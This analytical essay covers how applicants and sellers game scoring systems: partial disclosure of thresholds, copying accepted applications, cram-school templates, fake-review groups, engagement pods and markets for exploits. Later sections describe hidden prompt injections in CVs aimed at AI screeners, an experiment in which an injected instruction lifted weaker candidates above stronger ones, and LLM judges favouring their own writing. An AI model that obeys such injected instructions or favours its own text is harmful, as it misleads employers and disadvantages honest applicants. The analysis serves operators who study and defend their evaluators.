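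A small example from their paper, converted to the scale used above, shows how this can work better than both silence and full disclosure. Applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 60, and each point of movement uses up a tenth of the value of acceptance. The operator's secret bar is 62. One applicant is unqualified, with a true score of 57, and the other is qualified, with 61. Both think there is a 20% chance that the bar is 58, a 10% chance that it is 62 and a 70% chance that it is 64.

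- If the operator says nothing, the unqualified applicant moves to 64 to be certain of passing. This costs 0.7 and leaves a gain of 0.3, which is better than any other move, and she gets in.
- If it publishes the bar, she moves to 62 for a cost of 0.5 and gets in.
- If it says only that the bar isn't 64, the chance of 58 rises to two in three. Moving to 58 now gives her an expected gain of 0.57, compared with 0.5 for moving to 62. She settles for 58 and fails. The qualified applicant is close enough that making sure is cheap, so he moves one point to 62 and passes.

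If this operator could raise its bar to 70, it could publish that bar and get both decisions right. Partial disclosure is more useful when the bar can't go high enough. Suppose merit starts at 95 on the same scale. The robust bar would be 105, which is off the scale, and a published bar of 100 lets in everyone from 90 up.

Announcing a range for the bar can also keep people from stopping just short of it. Cohen and colleagues show that anyone who moves will go to the top of the range if people think every value in it is equally likely and it is narrower than the distance they are willing to move. An operator with a bar of 68 could say it is between 65 and 70. Everyone from 60 up would then aim for 70 and pass. With a range of 10 points or more, nobody would move.

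To choose a good announcement, the operator has to know what applicants already believe. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement can be computationally intractable even when all applicants start with the same beliefs. If groups start with different beliefs, as the groups studied by Bechavod and colleagues would, an announcement that misleads unqualified members of one group might give unqualified members of another the information they need. In interview experiments by Lakhiwal and colleagues, disclosing general criteria made applicants more honest. This much simpler kind of partial disclosure didn't depend on such careful tuning.

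### Copying people who got in

Many applicants make their application resemble one that was accepted instead of trying to infer the rule. This avoids the mistake that causes most of the harm in the models above, because an accepted application shows that one set of features passes, at least if the rule stays the same. In the worked example, an applicant with a true score of 62 who copies a friend accepted at 71 will pass, even if everyone around her thinks the threshold is 68.

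*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of copying. The simulated operator tries to treat similar people alike, so applicants can improve their chances by becoming more like someone who was accepted. Each applicant sees some similar accepted people and imitates whichever offers the best return. Applicants who see none don't change. More of the initially rejected applicants got in by copying than by responding independently, and the gap grew as the operator's definition of "similar" became looser. Classifiers trained on the assumption that people respond independently typically lost 2–4% of their accuracy when people copied instead, and about 1–2% when half of them did. Training on simulated copying recovered accuracy. The study used only linear classifiers and computer-generated behaviour, so it shows that an operator can prepare for the wrong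 kind of response, but not how often real applicants copy.

Copying can also be honest, as when a student imitates a successful classmate by studying as hard as she does instead of paying her to sit the exam. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models the choice between improving and faking for unqualified people who don't know exactly what score either will bring. Faking gives them the scores of a qualified person, but the operator catches it with probability ε. Trying to improve succeeds with probability q, and those who fail still gain a little.

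Suppose 80% of qualified people pass, and so do 40% of those who tried to improve and failed. Improvement works half the time, so trying to improve gives a 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% chance of passing. If the operator catches 10% of fakers and the rest pass as often as qualified people, faking gives a 0.9 × 80% = 72% chance, and people will fake unless it takes noticeably more effort or money than improving. If the operator catches 30%, the chance drops to 56%, and improving is the better choice when both take the same effort and money.

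The height of the bar also affects how many people fake, though not always in the way the standard model suggests. Xie and colleagues prove that when q + ε is at least 1, raising the bar always makes more people fake. When the bar is very high, hardly anybody passes through either honest work or faking, so honest work loses its advantage. When q + ε is below 1, faking is most common at some middle height and less common when the bar is lower or higher.

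They tested this on US credit-score distributions with assumed costs. With a threshold that ignored people's responses, the predicted chance that an unqualified Black applicant would fake was 51%. It fell to 28% with a threshold that anticipated responses and to 16% with a lower one that gave extra weight to encouraging improvement. For white applicants the figures were 33%, 21% and 14%. The lower thresholds cost the lender very little in either case. But the approach required a separate threshold for each racial group, and Bechavod and colleagues point out that regulators often demand the same rule for everyone.

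Copying also makes applications resemble each other. The standard model ignores any effects of this, because it assumes each person's best move depends only on the rule and on how hard it is for them to change their application. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that depends on what everyone else does. A university may not notice if a few applicants from one school falsely claim to have been top of the class. If many do, the claims stand out and may prompt an audit, so the operator can influence applicants through audits as well as through the rule. How far people are willing to move, which was fixed at 10 points in the worked example, then depends on how many others are making the same move.

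### Choosing between secrecy and publication

Whether to publish the bar depends partly on which mistakes matter more. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an evaluator sets a bar on a single scale, at or above the level that makes someone truly qualified, saying nothing never lets in more unqualified people than publishing the exact bar, whatever applicants believe. They also prove that, under the same conditions, publishing it turns away the fewest qualified people of any possible announcement. An operator that certifies pilots may reasonably prefer silence, while one that screens candidates for a scholarship interview should lean towards publishing, because a person will meet the candidates anyway.

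Scoring rules also tend not to stay secret. *Strategic Classification* gives two reasons: information about a rule leaks, and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. While a rule is secret, people with good connections or the money for a coach have an advantage. If an operator relies on secrecy because it never adjusted its rule, the rule will become less accurate as knowledge of it spreads. The operator may not notice, because applicants' scores will be rising.

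The strongest objection to publishing an exact rule is that the operator has to know how much effort gaming takes. In the worked example, a bar of 70 was right because everyone would raise their score by up to 10 points. Suppose a coach sells a template that halves the effort needed for each point, so that clients will raise their scores by up to 20. With the bar at 70, clients with true scores from 50 to just under 60 now get in. If the operator raises the bar to 80 to stop them, uncoached applicants with true scores from 60 to just under 70 can no longer reach it, although they are qualified. No single bar gets both groups right, whether or not the operator publishes it. Publishing the rule helps put applicants on an equal footing if the coach sells information about it, but helps much less if the coach sells an easier way to satisfy it.

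For most operators, the best policy is probably to publish in detail the criteria that applicants can meet only by doing better work, and to stop using features that are easy to fake. Hiding the weight of an easily faked feature is a stopgap while the operator looks for a replacement. Publishing the criteria also gives isolated groups information they would otherwise lack and makes a leak less damaging.

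### What changes with a language-model judge

None of the simulations above used a language-model judge, and several of their assumptions look doubtful for one.

The effort needed to raise a score matters most. In the standard model, bigger changes take more effort, which separates qualified people from unqualified ones. With a language model, an applicant can rewrite every sentence of a letter with about the same effort as changing one. If gaining 40 points takes no more effort than gaining 5, the robust bar is at the top of the scale or beyond it, and raising the bar achieves nothing. GPT-4.1's near-perfect marks for its own Estonian exam essays also suggest this problem. If so, the operator has to find evidence that is still hard to fake, such as a live conversation or a record that somebody else can confirm.

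The operator of a simple scorer can disclose the whole rule by publishing a formula, but publishing a language-model judge's prompt and rubric discloses only part of it, because the scores also depend on model behaviour that even the operator can't fully describe. Any real disclosure policy for such a judge is therefore partial, and full disclosure in the theory's sense isn't possible.

Secrecy also gives less protection when the operator uses a commercial model that anyone can buy access to. Ghalme and colleagues' borrowers learned from past cases, which are hard to collect, but applicants can get practice scores from the same commercial model, using a guessed rubric, as often as they like. Those scores won't match the operator's exactly, but they may well show which changes help. A number like 4,096 is then no longer a generous upper limit on how many cases applicants can learn from.

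The same submission may also get different scores on different runs, or after the provider updates the model. An accepted application no longer proves that a similar one would pass, so copying is less reliable, but applicants who can resubmit may get in by luck. The theory also doesn't cover prompt injection. In the standard model, people choose features and the operator's rule then scores them, whereas applicants who inject instructions try to change the rule while the judge is applying it.

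### Making the estimate

An operator can estimate its price of opacity by repeating Ghalme and colleagues' experiment on its own records. It needs a set of submissions whose real quality it knows independently of the evaluator. It shows some testers scored cases that an applicant could plausibly have seen and asks them to revise the submissions to pass. Other testers do the same with the actual rule, or with the full prompt and rubric if the evaluator is a language model. Both groups should make only changes that don't affect real quality. The estimate is the difference in the evaluator's error rate between the two groups.

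The operator should give testers different numbers of cases, perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000, because a coach might hold closer to the largest number. It should also draw some sets from a single school or region, to see whether different groups reach different conclusions, and let some testers copy an accepted submission. If the judge is a language model, testers should also have access to a public model. If testers do as well with 10 cases as with 1,000, giving applicants less feedback will not keep the rule secret.

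## Tracing how exploits are found, shared and sold

A coach who uses a thousand scored cases needs a source for them. Some cram-school instructors in Korea collect past questions from the TOEFL, an English test that many universities use for admissions, and teach memorised answers to them. For *Cheating on Testing* (2022), Nahee Kim followed university students preparing for the test. She reports that if a question from an instructor's collection comes up in the real exam, the instructor becomes well known and more students enrol. She also cites the language-testing researcher Glenn Fulcher on companies that pay test takers to remember questions and then sell the questions online.

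An exploit can go through five stages between the person who first notices it and the people who buy it. The operator usually sees more at the later stages.

| Stage | What people do | What the operator can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Notice or guess what earns a high score | Very little, unless somebody submits an obvious experiment |
| Testing | Try variations and compare the scores | Repeat attempts, and submissions that differ in only one respect |
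| Packaging | Turn the finding into a template, a tutorial or a service | The product, if the operator gets hold of a copy |
| Distribution | Post it, teach it or recruit members | Videos, forum threads, public lectures and adverts for groups |
| Sale | Charge for it | Prices, stock and the results of test purchases |

Many exploits skip a stage, because people give some tips away instead of selling them and often pass on advice that nobody has tested. The evaluator's operator won't see tests that people run on a commercial language model.

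### Free advice about CVs

Tips for getting a CV past screening software mostly spread for free. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) reports that in 2024 the TikTok creator Cami Petyn said she had succeeded by adding the job description to her CV in small white letters. By 2025 the popular version was a hidden instruction to a language model, which was circulating on TikTok, Reddit and Tumblr.

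Applicants put very little work into adding hidden text to their CVs. In The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, which reprints a New York Times report, Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old applicant, says he got the idea from TikTok in July 2025 and used it in his CV immediately. A recent graduate looking for work in psychology read about the trick on social media and asked ChatGPT to write the hidden text for her. When a chatbot will write the text, a seller has little left to charge for. A few people put in more work, such as the candidate who hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a photo.

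The operator can watch the same videos as the applicants. Since applicants copy each other's wording, the operator can also search submissions for phrases from popular posts. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, keeps updating its software in this way and now finds hidden text in about a tenth of the CVs it scans with AI.

### Do the CV tricks work?

Mike Peditto, a recruiter quoted by Rumage, says they don't. He thinks very few companies just give a CV to ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good, and a recruiter who reads the CV can ignore the software's recommendation. Applicant-tracking software also strips out formatting, which makes white text visible, and the recruiters Peditto has talked to almost always eliminate candidates who use it. But in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), another recruiter says the trick does break screening systems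 and doesn't blame candidates for using it.

Some applicants report success. The graduate got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary CV, then six from about 30 with the hidden text, and a medical business hired her. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, got five interview invitations within days of uploading his altered CV, although at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him.

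The graduate's jump in interviews could be luck. If seven interviews fell at random among 90 applications, six or more would land in a particular group of 30 only about once in 200 times. But if 10,000 applicants each got seven interviews from 90 applications and the trick did nothing, about 50 of them would still see a jump at least this big, and they would be the ones most likely to post about it or talk to a reporter. Her second batch of applications may also have gone to different employers, or gone out at a better time of year.

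The recruiters' evidence has the opposite bias, because they can't count hidden text they never notice. The recruiter who received Oliver's CV saw the line only because he had turned all the text black, and ManpowerGroup discovered some instructions only after they had got past its software. Recruiters also have an interest in telling applicants that the trick fails.

Both sides could be right about different employers, since an instruction that works on an unprotected language model is unlikely to affect a keyword matcher much. An operator can test its own system on stored CVs. To settle the question for the job market, someone would have to send matched CVs to real employers, adding the text to a random half.

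With little extra work, recruiters can also help catch some of the tricks that succeed. Ondřej Šebela, who heads a Czech recruitment company, says in Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026) that a recruiter who opens a CV and finds that it doesn't match the AI's assessment will immediately look more closely. If recruiters log these mismatches, the operator gets a list of submissions to check for exploits.

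### Cram schools and their templates

Coaching for language tests is a large business. Jieun Kim analysed ten publicly available TOEFL writing lectures from two Korean cram schools with a combined revenue of more than $150 million in 2019 (University of Hawaii, *Ph.D. Student Jieun Kim*). The lectures taught vocabulary, grammar and essay organisation, which could improve a student's writing. They gave about as much attention to methods that raise the score without improving the writing, including memorising templates, inventing examples and gaming the scoring system.

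Sugene Kim (2021) interviewed four Korean students for *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, and their accounts suggest that paying for this kind of coaching is common. In TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style*, a tutor who works in Korea describes the essay templates that students buy. A template might have 300 or 350 words, and the student adds 20 or 30 to fit the question. Tutors hand out several templates to cover the likely topics. The most successful tutors become stars, including one whom students call "the Writing sniper".

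According to Nahee Kim, the four students reached their target scores quickly, but their academic writing did not develop. This is gaming by the causal definition, though the evidence is four students' accounts of themselves. The "sniper" also had a reputation for impressing human raters, so a scoring model trained on human raters' marks would probably give his templates high scores too.

Coaches don't always teach exploits. *Inside the digital hagwons* (Jieun Kim, 2024), a later study of reading lectures for the same test, found that the lectures mostly taught relevant skills such as reading strategies. Test-takers can't answer comprehension questions with a memorised text, so the coaches presumably had less to gain from teaching exploits.

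A test company can easily observe much of this. Samant and colleagues note that a web search for templates for Pearson's test brings up forums, influencers and preparation companies that promise high scores. After Pearson introduced its template detector, the same channels spread the news that the "algorithm had changed", and Pearson's staff read it there. But the tutors in Korea make a different template for each student, which makes matching essays much harder to find. To learn what those students memorise, the company would probably have to enrol somebody in the course.

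### Fake-review groups

Many online sellers raise their products' scores by paying for reviews. A product's star rating and number of reviews affect where it appears in Amazon's search results. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. A member buys the product and leaves a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24.

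Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 active groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, so sellers posted about 13,000 requests daily, counting repeats across groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

After a seller began recruiting, the product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The rating began to fall after about two weeks. Weekly sales rose from around 16 units to 20, though sellers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. To separate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy and concluded that rating manipulation has a large causal effect on sales.

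After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, with the sharpest increase for new products and those with few reviews. The fake reviews had raised ratings above what customers thought the products deserved. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by some economists, that fake reviews could work like advertising for good products that nobody has heard of yet.

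Amazon could have observed much of this trade. A simple search turned up the groups, and research assistants who joined them identified about 1,500 products from the sellers' posts. The trade also shows up in Amazon's own data. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, a researcher explains that sellers have to buy from a fairly small pool of reviewers, so their products form clusters that share reviewers.

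Enforcement can make the trade harder to watch. The Hustle's *5-star phonies* reports that sellers moved to more secretive places after Amazon cracked down. The reporter still found more than 150 private Facebook groups in two weeks, along with tutorials on gaming the rankings. An AI shopping assistant that reads reviews before recommending a product would probably read the fake ones too, which gives sellers another reason to buy them.

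### Engagement pods

An engagement pod is a group of social media creators who agree to like and comment on each other's posts. In *Influencer Cartels*, Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar (2024) studied nine pods that one organiser ran on the messaging app Telegram. Advertisers pay many smaller influencers according to their past engagement, and the pods promised to help members "attract lucrative brand partnerships". Before submitting a link to an Instagram post, a member had to like and write meaningful comments on at least the last five posts from other members, a rule enforced by software. Instagram's ranking algorithm shows posts with more engagement to more people, so a few comments from the pod can lead to more comments.

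A pod is useless to a single creator, so its members have to recruit. Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020), in *The Pod People*, report that a Google search easily finds pods and that joining takes little. Pods also advertise on each other's message boards, and only 4% required a minimum number of followers, according to MediaPost's *Pod People Are Gaming Instagram Engagement Rates*. An operator that finds one pod can therefore use it to find others. It can also look for their effects. Weerasinghe and colleagues built two models that detect posts from different kinds of pod, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.94. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a random pod post a higher score than a random ordinary one.)

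infoDOCKET's *Social Media Manipulation Researchers Use Machine Learning to Unearth Underground Instagram Pods* (2020) describes a study of 1.8 million posts from 111,455 Instagram accounts in more than 400 pods. Interaction at least doubled for 70% of users, and later posts by the same people also drew more comments that were probably genuine. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar found that influencers in their data got more engagement and sponsorship after joining pods, but say they can't show that the pods caused anything beyond the members' own likes and comments.

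Pod engagement can have some value for the advertiser. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar compared the topics each influencer posted about with those of the people who engaged with them. In the six general pods, the match was almost as poor as with a random Instagram user. In the three pods that accepted only certain topics, it was much closer to that of natural engagement. They estimate that an advertiser who pays the full price for pod engagement gets 3–18% of the value from a general pod and 60–85% from a topic pod.

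Instagram considers pods a violation of its policies and has closed some with hundreds of thousands of members. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned buying and selling fake indicators of influence, such as followers and views, but the rule doesn't directly cover pod members who swap engagement without paying. Creators also trade advice. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar cite Cotter's study of influencers' discussions in closed Facebook groups, including those about pods.

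### What fake engagement costs

Creators who don't want to comment on strangers' posts can pay for engagement instead. *DarkGram* (2024) covers 68 Telegram channels that advertised likes, follows and comments for 57 platforms. The channels promoted 4,051 websites that sell such services.

Sellers of fake engagement often need fake accounts, and opening one usually requires a phone number that can receive a verification code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. Most of the figures below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which covers the first year of this price index, to July 2025. The last row comes from He and colleagues.

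| What the buyer gets | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Code for one account, Russia | $0.08 |
| Code for one account, UK | $0.10 |
| Code for one account, US | $0.26 |
| Code for one account, Australia | $3.24 |
| Code for one account, Japan | $4.93 |
| Instagram or X account, world average | $0.10 |
| Amazon account, world average | $0.12 |
| WhatsApp account, world average | $1.02 |
| 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments (2022 study) | About €10 |
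| One five-star Amazon review (2019–2020) | Refund of the product, $33 on average |

An operator can use the price to judge roughly how hard its defences are to get past. Phone verification codes cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are expensive there and buyers have to show photo ID. A fake comment costs 450 times as much as a fake view. Amazon's filters tend to catch reviews from bots and cheap overseas workers, so sellers recruit real American customers with a history of reviews, and each review costs the seller a whole product.

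If an operator tightens its checks and the price of beating them doesn't change, the new checks probably have little effect. A price rise is harder to interpret because demand also affects prices. For example, in the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. An operator should therefore compare the price of beating its checks with prices for similar platforms over the same period.

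### Why information is hard to sell

Fake accounts and reviews have a market price because each one takes something to produce, such as a SIM card or a customer's time. Advice about what an evaluator rewards, by contrast, may take months of trials to work out but no effort to copy. The first buyer can resell it or give it away, and the seller then has to compete with free copies of it. Samant and colleagues found their example of an essay template on Course Hero, a website where students share study documents.

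Coaches have some protection against leaked templates. If a tutor writes a separate template for each student, a student who passes theirs on risks handing in the same essay as somebody else. A cram school also sells homework, practice groups and lessons with a famous teacher, which a leaked template doesn't include. And when a test company updates its detector, old templates lose value, but coaches get a reason to sell new ones.

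Buyers also have trouble judging quality. Even in the market for verification codes, where a buyer knows at once whether a code worked, quality varies widely. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. With the first provider, a buyer who had to pay for failures would spend nearly five times the listed price per verified account.

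Somebody who buys a template learns much less from using it, because they get one score, which also depends on the question, their English and luck. Many TOEFL candidates take the test several times, and retaking it can by itself make a coach look good. If a student's scores vary randomly around the same average in a bell curve, the best of four attempts is typically about one standard deviation above that average, without any coaching.

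Sellers therefore rely on displays of success. Of the 68 channels in *DarkGram*, 39 posted images as "proof" that their services worked. Sellers can easily fake such images or show only the successes, and a cram-school instructor who becomes famous for predicting an exam question may just have been lucky. Useless advice can sell for years in such a market, so an exploit's popularity is poor evidence that it works. Some buyers have doubts. One student Nahee Kim interviewed said that her course tested only her memorisation skills, but she had enrolled because she didn't know how to prepare for the speaking section on her own.

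### Keeping an exploit, selling it or giving it away

Someone who finds an exploit gains by selling it if

m × p − s > L

where m is the number of buyers, p is the price each of them pays and s is the cost of reaching them. L is what the finder loses in their own use of the exploit, because competitors catch up and the operator may close it.

For a test tutor, L is close to zero, so tutors have a strong incentive to sell exploits. They don't need a score themselves, and a language test doesn't limit how many people can do well, so one client's success doesn't hurt another's chances.

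An applicant who has just found a job also has little to lose, but can't charge much, since strangers have no reason to believe the trick works and can find similar ones for free. It makes sense to give the trick away, particularly for a creator who earns money or status from views. An applicant who is still looking should be more careful about telling people who want the same job. L is negative for a pod member, because each new member adds engagement.

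A firm has the most reason to keep an exploit secret when it submits work to the same evaluator every week and competes with others for the top places. These exploits will rarely show up on social media, so an operator that monitors only public channels will miss some of the most valuable ones. The operator has to look for them in its own scores and outcomes.

Sellers also have to decide how much to advertise, since the operator can read the adverts too. Suppose a tutor who relies on word of mouth sells ten templates a month for two years before the operator responds, making 240 sales. If advertising raises sales to 100 a month but the operator responds sooner, the tutor sells more in total only if the response takes longer than 2.4 months. It must take slightly longer than that for the extra sales to cover the cost of the adverts.

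Amazon responded too slowly to discourage sellers. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that He and colleagues saw in the Facebook groups, compared with 23% on other products. It was apparently identifying many of the fakes, but half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days.

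## Working out what an exploit is worth as more people use it

When a score fills a fixed number of places, one person's gain is another's loss, so an exploit helps each user less as more competitors adopt it. This is known as saturation. For example, a CV trick may stop helping once a thousand rivals have copied it. But every student who buys a tutor's template can pass the same language test, because the number of passes isn't fixed.

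### Contests for a fixed number of places

Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 places, and an exploit puts everyone who uses it ahead of everyone who doesn't. Without the exploit, each applicant has a 10% chance. If 5 people use it, each is sure of a place, and the other 95 compete for the remaining 5 places with a chance of about 5% each. If 20 people use it, each has a 50% chance and the other 80 have no chance. If all 100 use it, each has a 10% chance again, despite the time or money spent on the exploit.

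At that point, the exploit is worth nothing compared with a world where it doesn't exist. But an applicant who stopped using it would rank behind the other 99 and lose a 10% chance of a place, so it is still worth that much to each of them. Applicants can only choose whether to use it themselves, so they keep using it.

The second comparison also limits what a seller can charge. The last applicant to join would pay up to a tenth of what a place is worth. If all 100 paid that much, together they would spend the full value of the ten places and end up with the chances they started with. If the price were a fifth of a place's value, about 50 people would buy. Each would have a 20% chance, which just covers the price, and the 50 who didn't buy would have no chance at all. Early buyers do much better than this, so their success stories, even when true, are of little use to later buyers deciding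 whether to pay.

When all applicants are equally good, the exploit can't harm the operator, because any ten will do. Suppose instead that applicants differ in quality, that the evaluator ranks them correctly apart from the exploit, and that the exploit's users are a random sample of applicants. The last column of the table shows how many of the ten best applicants would then get in on average.

| Users | Chance for each user | Chance for each non-user | How many of the ten best get in |
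|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 5 |
| 100 | 10% | – | 10 |

Selection is worst when there are as many users as places. The users then take every place, and on average only one of them is among the ten best. When there are more users than places, they compete with each other, and the evaluator sorts them by quality again. A popular exploit can do less damage to selection than one that only a few people know, provided the evaluator can still tell the users apart. It can if the exploit adds the same bonus to every user's score, but not if the exploit replaces the evidence the evaluator relied on.

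### Tests with a pass mark

Suppose candidates in a language test need 65 points to pass, and a memorised template adds 5. Anyone whose real level is at least 60 can pass by using the template. Its value to each user doesn't fall as more candidates learn it, so there is no saturation.

The score becomes less useful to the people who rely on it when only some candidates use the template. Suppose the template adds 5 points, half the candidates at every level use it, and as many candidates have a real level of 60 as of 65. Half of those who score 65 are then really at 60, and a university can't tell which half. If everyone used the template, the university could raise its requirement from 65 to 70 and admit the same students as before, but with mixed use no single requirement is right for both groups. The score is least informative when about half the candidates use the template.

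Many evaluators combine a pass mark with a contest. If a university raises its requirement whenever too many applicants reach it, candidates are in effect competing for places, and the template eventually loses its value. Amazon allows any number of sellers to have a high star rating but also ranks products in search results, where only one can come first.

### Injected text in a ranking of CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested saturation directly in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, an advertisement for an IT support job and ten made-up CVs, and asked for a ranking with no ties. They then added one sentence to some of the CVs. The sentence either praised the candidate or instructed the model to put the candidate first, and it gave no new qualifications.

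In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, half of the ten had five years and half had ten. The table shows how many places a CV gained on average when it was the only one with the added sentence, with how often it moved up at all in brackets.

| Altered CV | Model | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
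| One of ten equal candidates | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| More experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| More experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Among ten equal candidates the average position is 5.5, so an altered CV can gain at most 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek the average gains were more than 4 places, which means it usually ranked the altered CV at or near the top.

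Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtook stronger ones, which understates the result for DeepSeek and the instruction. Five candidates in a pool of ten can't have an average position worse than eighth, so if they gain 6.5 places on average, they must finish at an average of about 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice their experience.

The researchers then added the sentence to more of the ten equal CVs. With DeepSeek, the average gain and the share of CVs that moved up both fell steadily, and were close to zero once about 80% of the CVs contained it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern for the instruction but barely responded to praise, however many CVs contained it.

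Some of this decline is arithmetic. A strict ranking of ten people has a fixed set of places, so when everyone adds the sentence, the average gain is zero. If eight of the ten add it, they gain only one place on average, even if the sentence always lifts its users above everyone who doesn't use it.

The share of users who moved up is more informative. If eight users had risen above the other two and otherwise kept their order, about two-thirds of the eight would have gained at least one place. The actual share was close to zero, so DeepSeek apparently stopped giving the sentence much credit when nearly every CV contained it.

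Real CVs may still be far from this point. ManpowerGroup's rate of about one in ten would mean one altered CV in each pool, the case where the exploit was worth most. But the experiment used synthetic CVs and one job advertisement, included no defences against injection, and tested two models that are no longer current. It is therefore better evidence of how the benefit falls as more people use the exploit than of how large the benefit would be with an employer today.

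### When every applicant writes with AI

Using AI writing tools is a more ordinary way to raise a score, and applicants may not think of it as gaming. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a language model prefers its own writing. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI tools were common, and had models write a new opening summary from the rest of each CV. Each model then compared its own summary with a person's and picked one as the stronger.

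With writing quality statistically controlled, the five larger models with the strongest bias favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model picks its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs. In a smaller check with 18 human judges, the models chose their own summaries even where the judges preferred the human-written ones. Preferences between a model's own summaries and other models' were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

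Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting four candidates from ten, five with human-written CVs and five with CVs written by the evaluator's own model. Candidates who had used the model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation. If all ten used it, each would have a 40% chance, the same as if none did, and anyone who went back to writing unaided would be at a disadvantage.

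Prompting the evaluator to ignore who or what had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small models that could outvote the evaluator reduced the bias to between 23 and 30 points. But two models that chose at random would also reduce the bias, so an operator should check that such a panel still picks the better candidates.

If every applicant uses AI, the advantage may depend on which model they use. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of these models then scored the applications, in a total of 414,000 evaluations. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were more recent than those in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

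When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above average on a 10-point scale. Those by Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run free on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below average. These differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CV, and the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The two small models still came last. Most evaluators still favoured their own letters slightly, by up to 0.22 points.

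Pagan and colleagues then looked for the most harmful pairing of models by giving the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the stronger group and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker group, which pushed an extra 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates (7.3 percentage points) out of the top half. Even when both groups used the same model, adding the letters pushed out 7.6–9.5% of the stronger candidates, or about two of the 25.

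The harm in a real applicant pool would probably be smaller, because strong candidates don't all use the worst tool while weak ones use a good one. The candidates also hadn't applied for these jobs. Still, the experiment shows that applicants can remain unequal even when everyone uses the same exploit. They all had AI-written letters, but those who couldn't pay for a better model did worse.

### When the evidence itself disappears

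Self-preference would matter less if letters still contained good evidence about applicants. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines whether they do, using applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. A language model graded how closely each application was tailored to the job, from 0 to 18. Bids ranged from $30 to $250, and before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less.

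Tailoring was informative because it took effort, though not much. The average worker spent about a minute and a half reading the advertisement and writing the application. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored applications and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of such a rating.

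In April 2023 the platform introduced an AI writing tool. Applications written with it averaged 11.9 points for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT. Among applications from after March 2024, tailoring no longer predicted how the job would turn out, and a one-standard-deviation difference was worth only $14.85. Among those written with the tool, applications that workers spent more time on tended to be less tailored. Tailoring scores were more spread out than before, so the applications hadn't all become alike, but the differences now indicated little about the worker.

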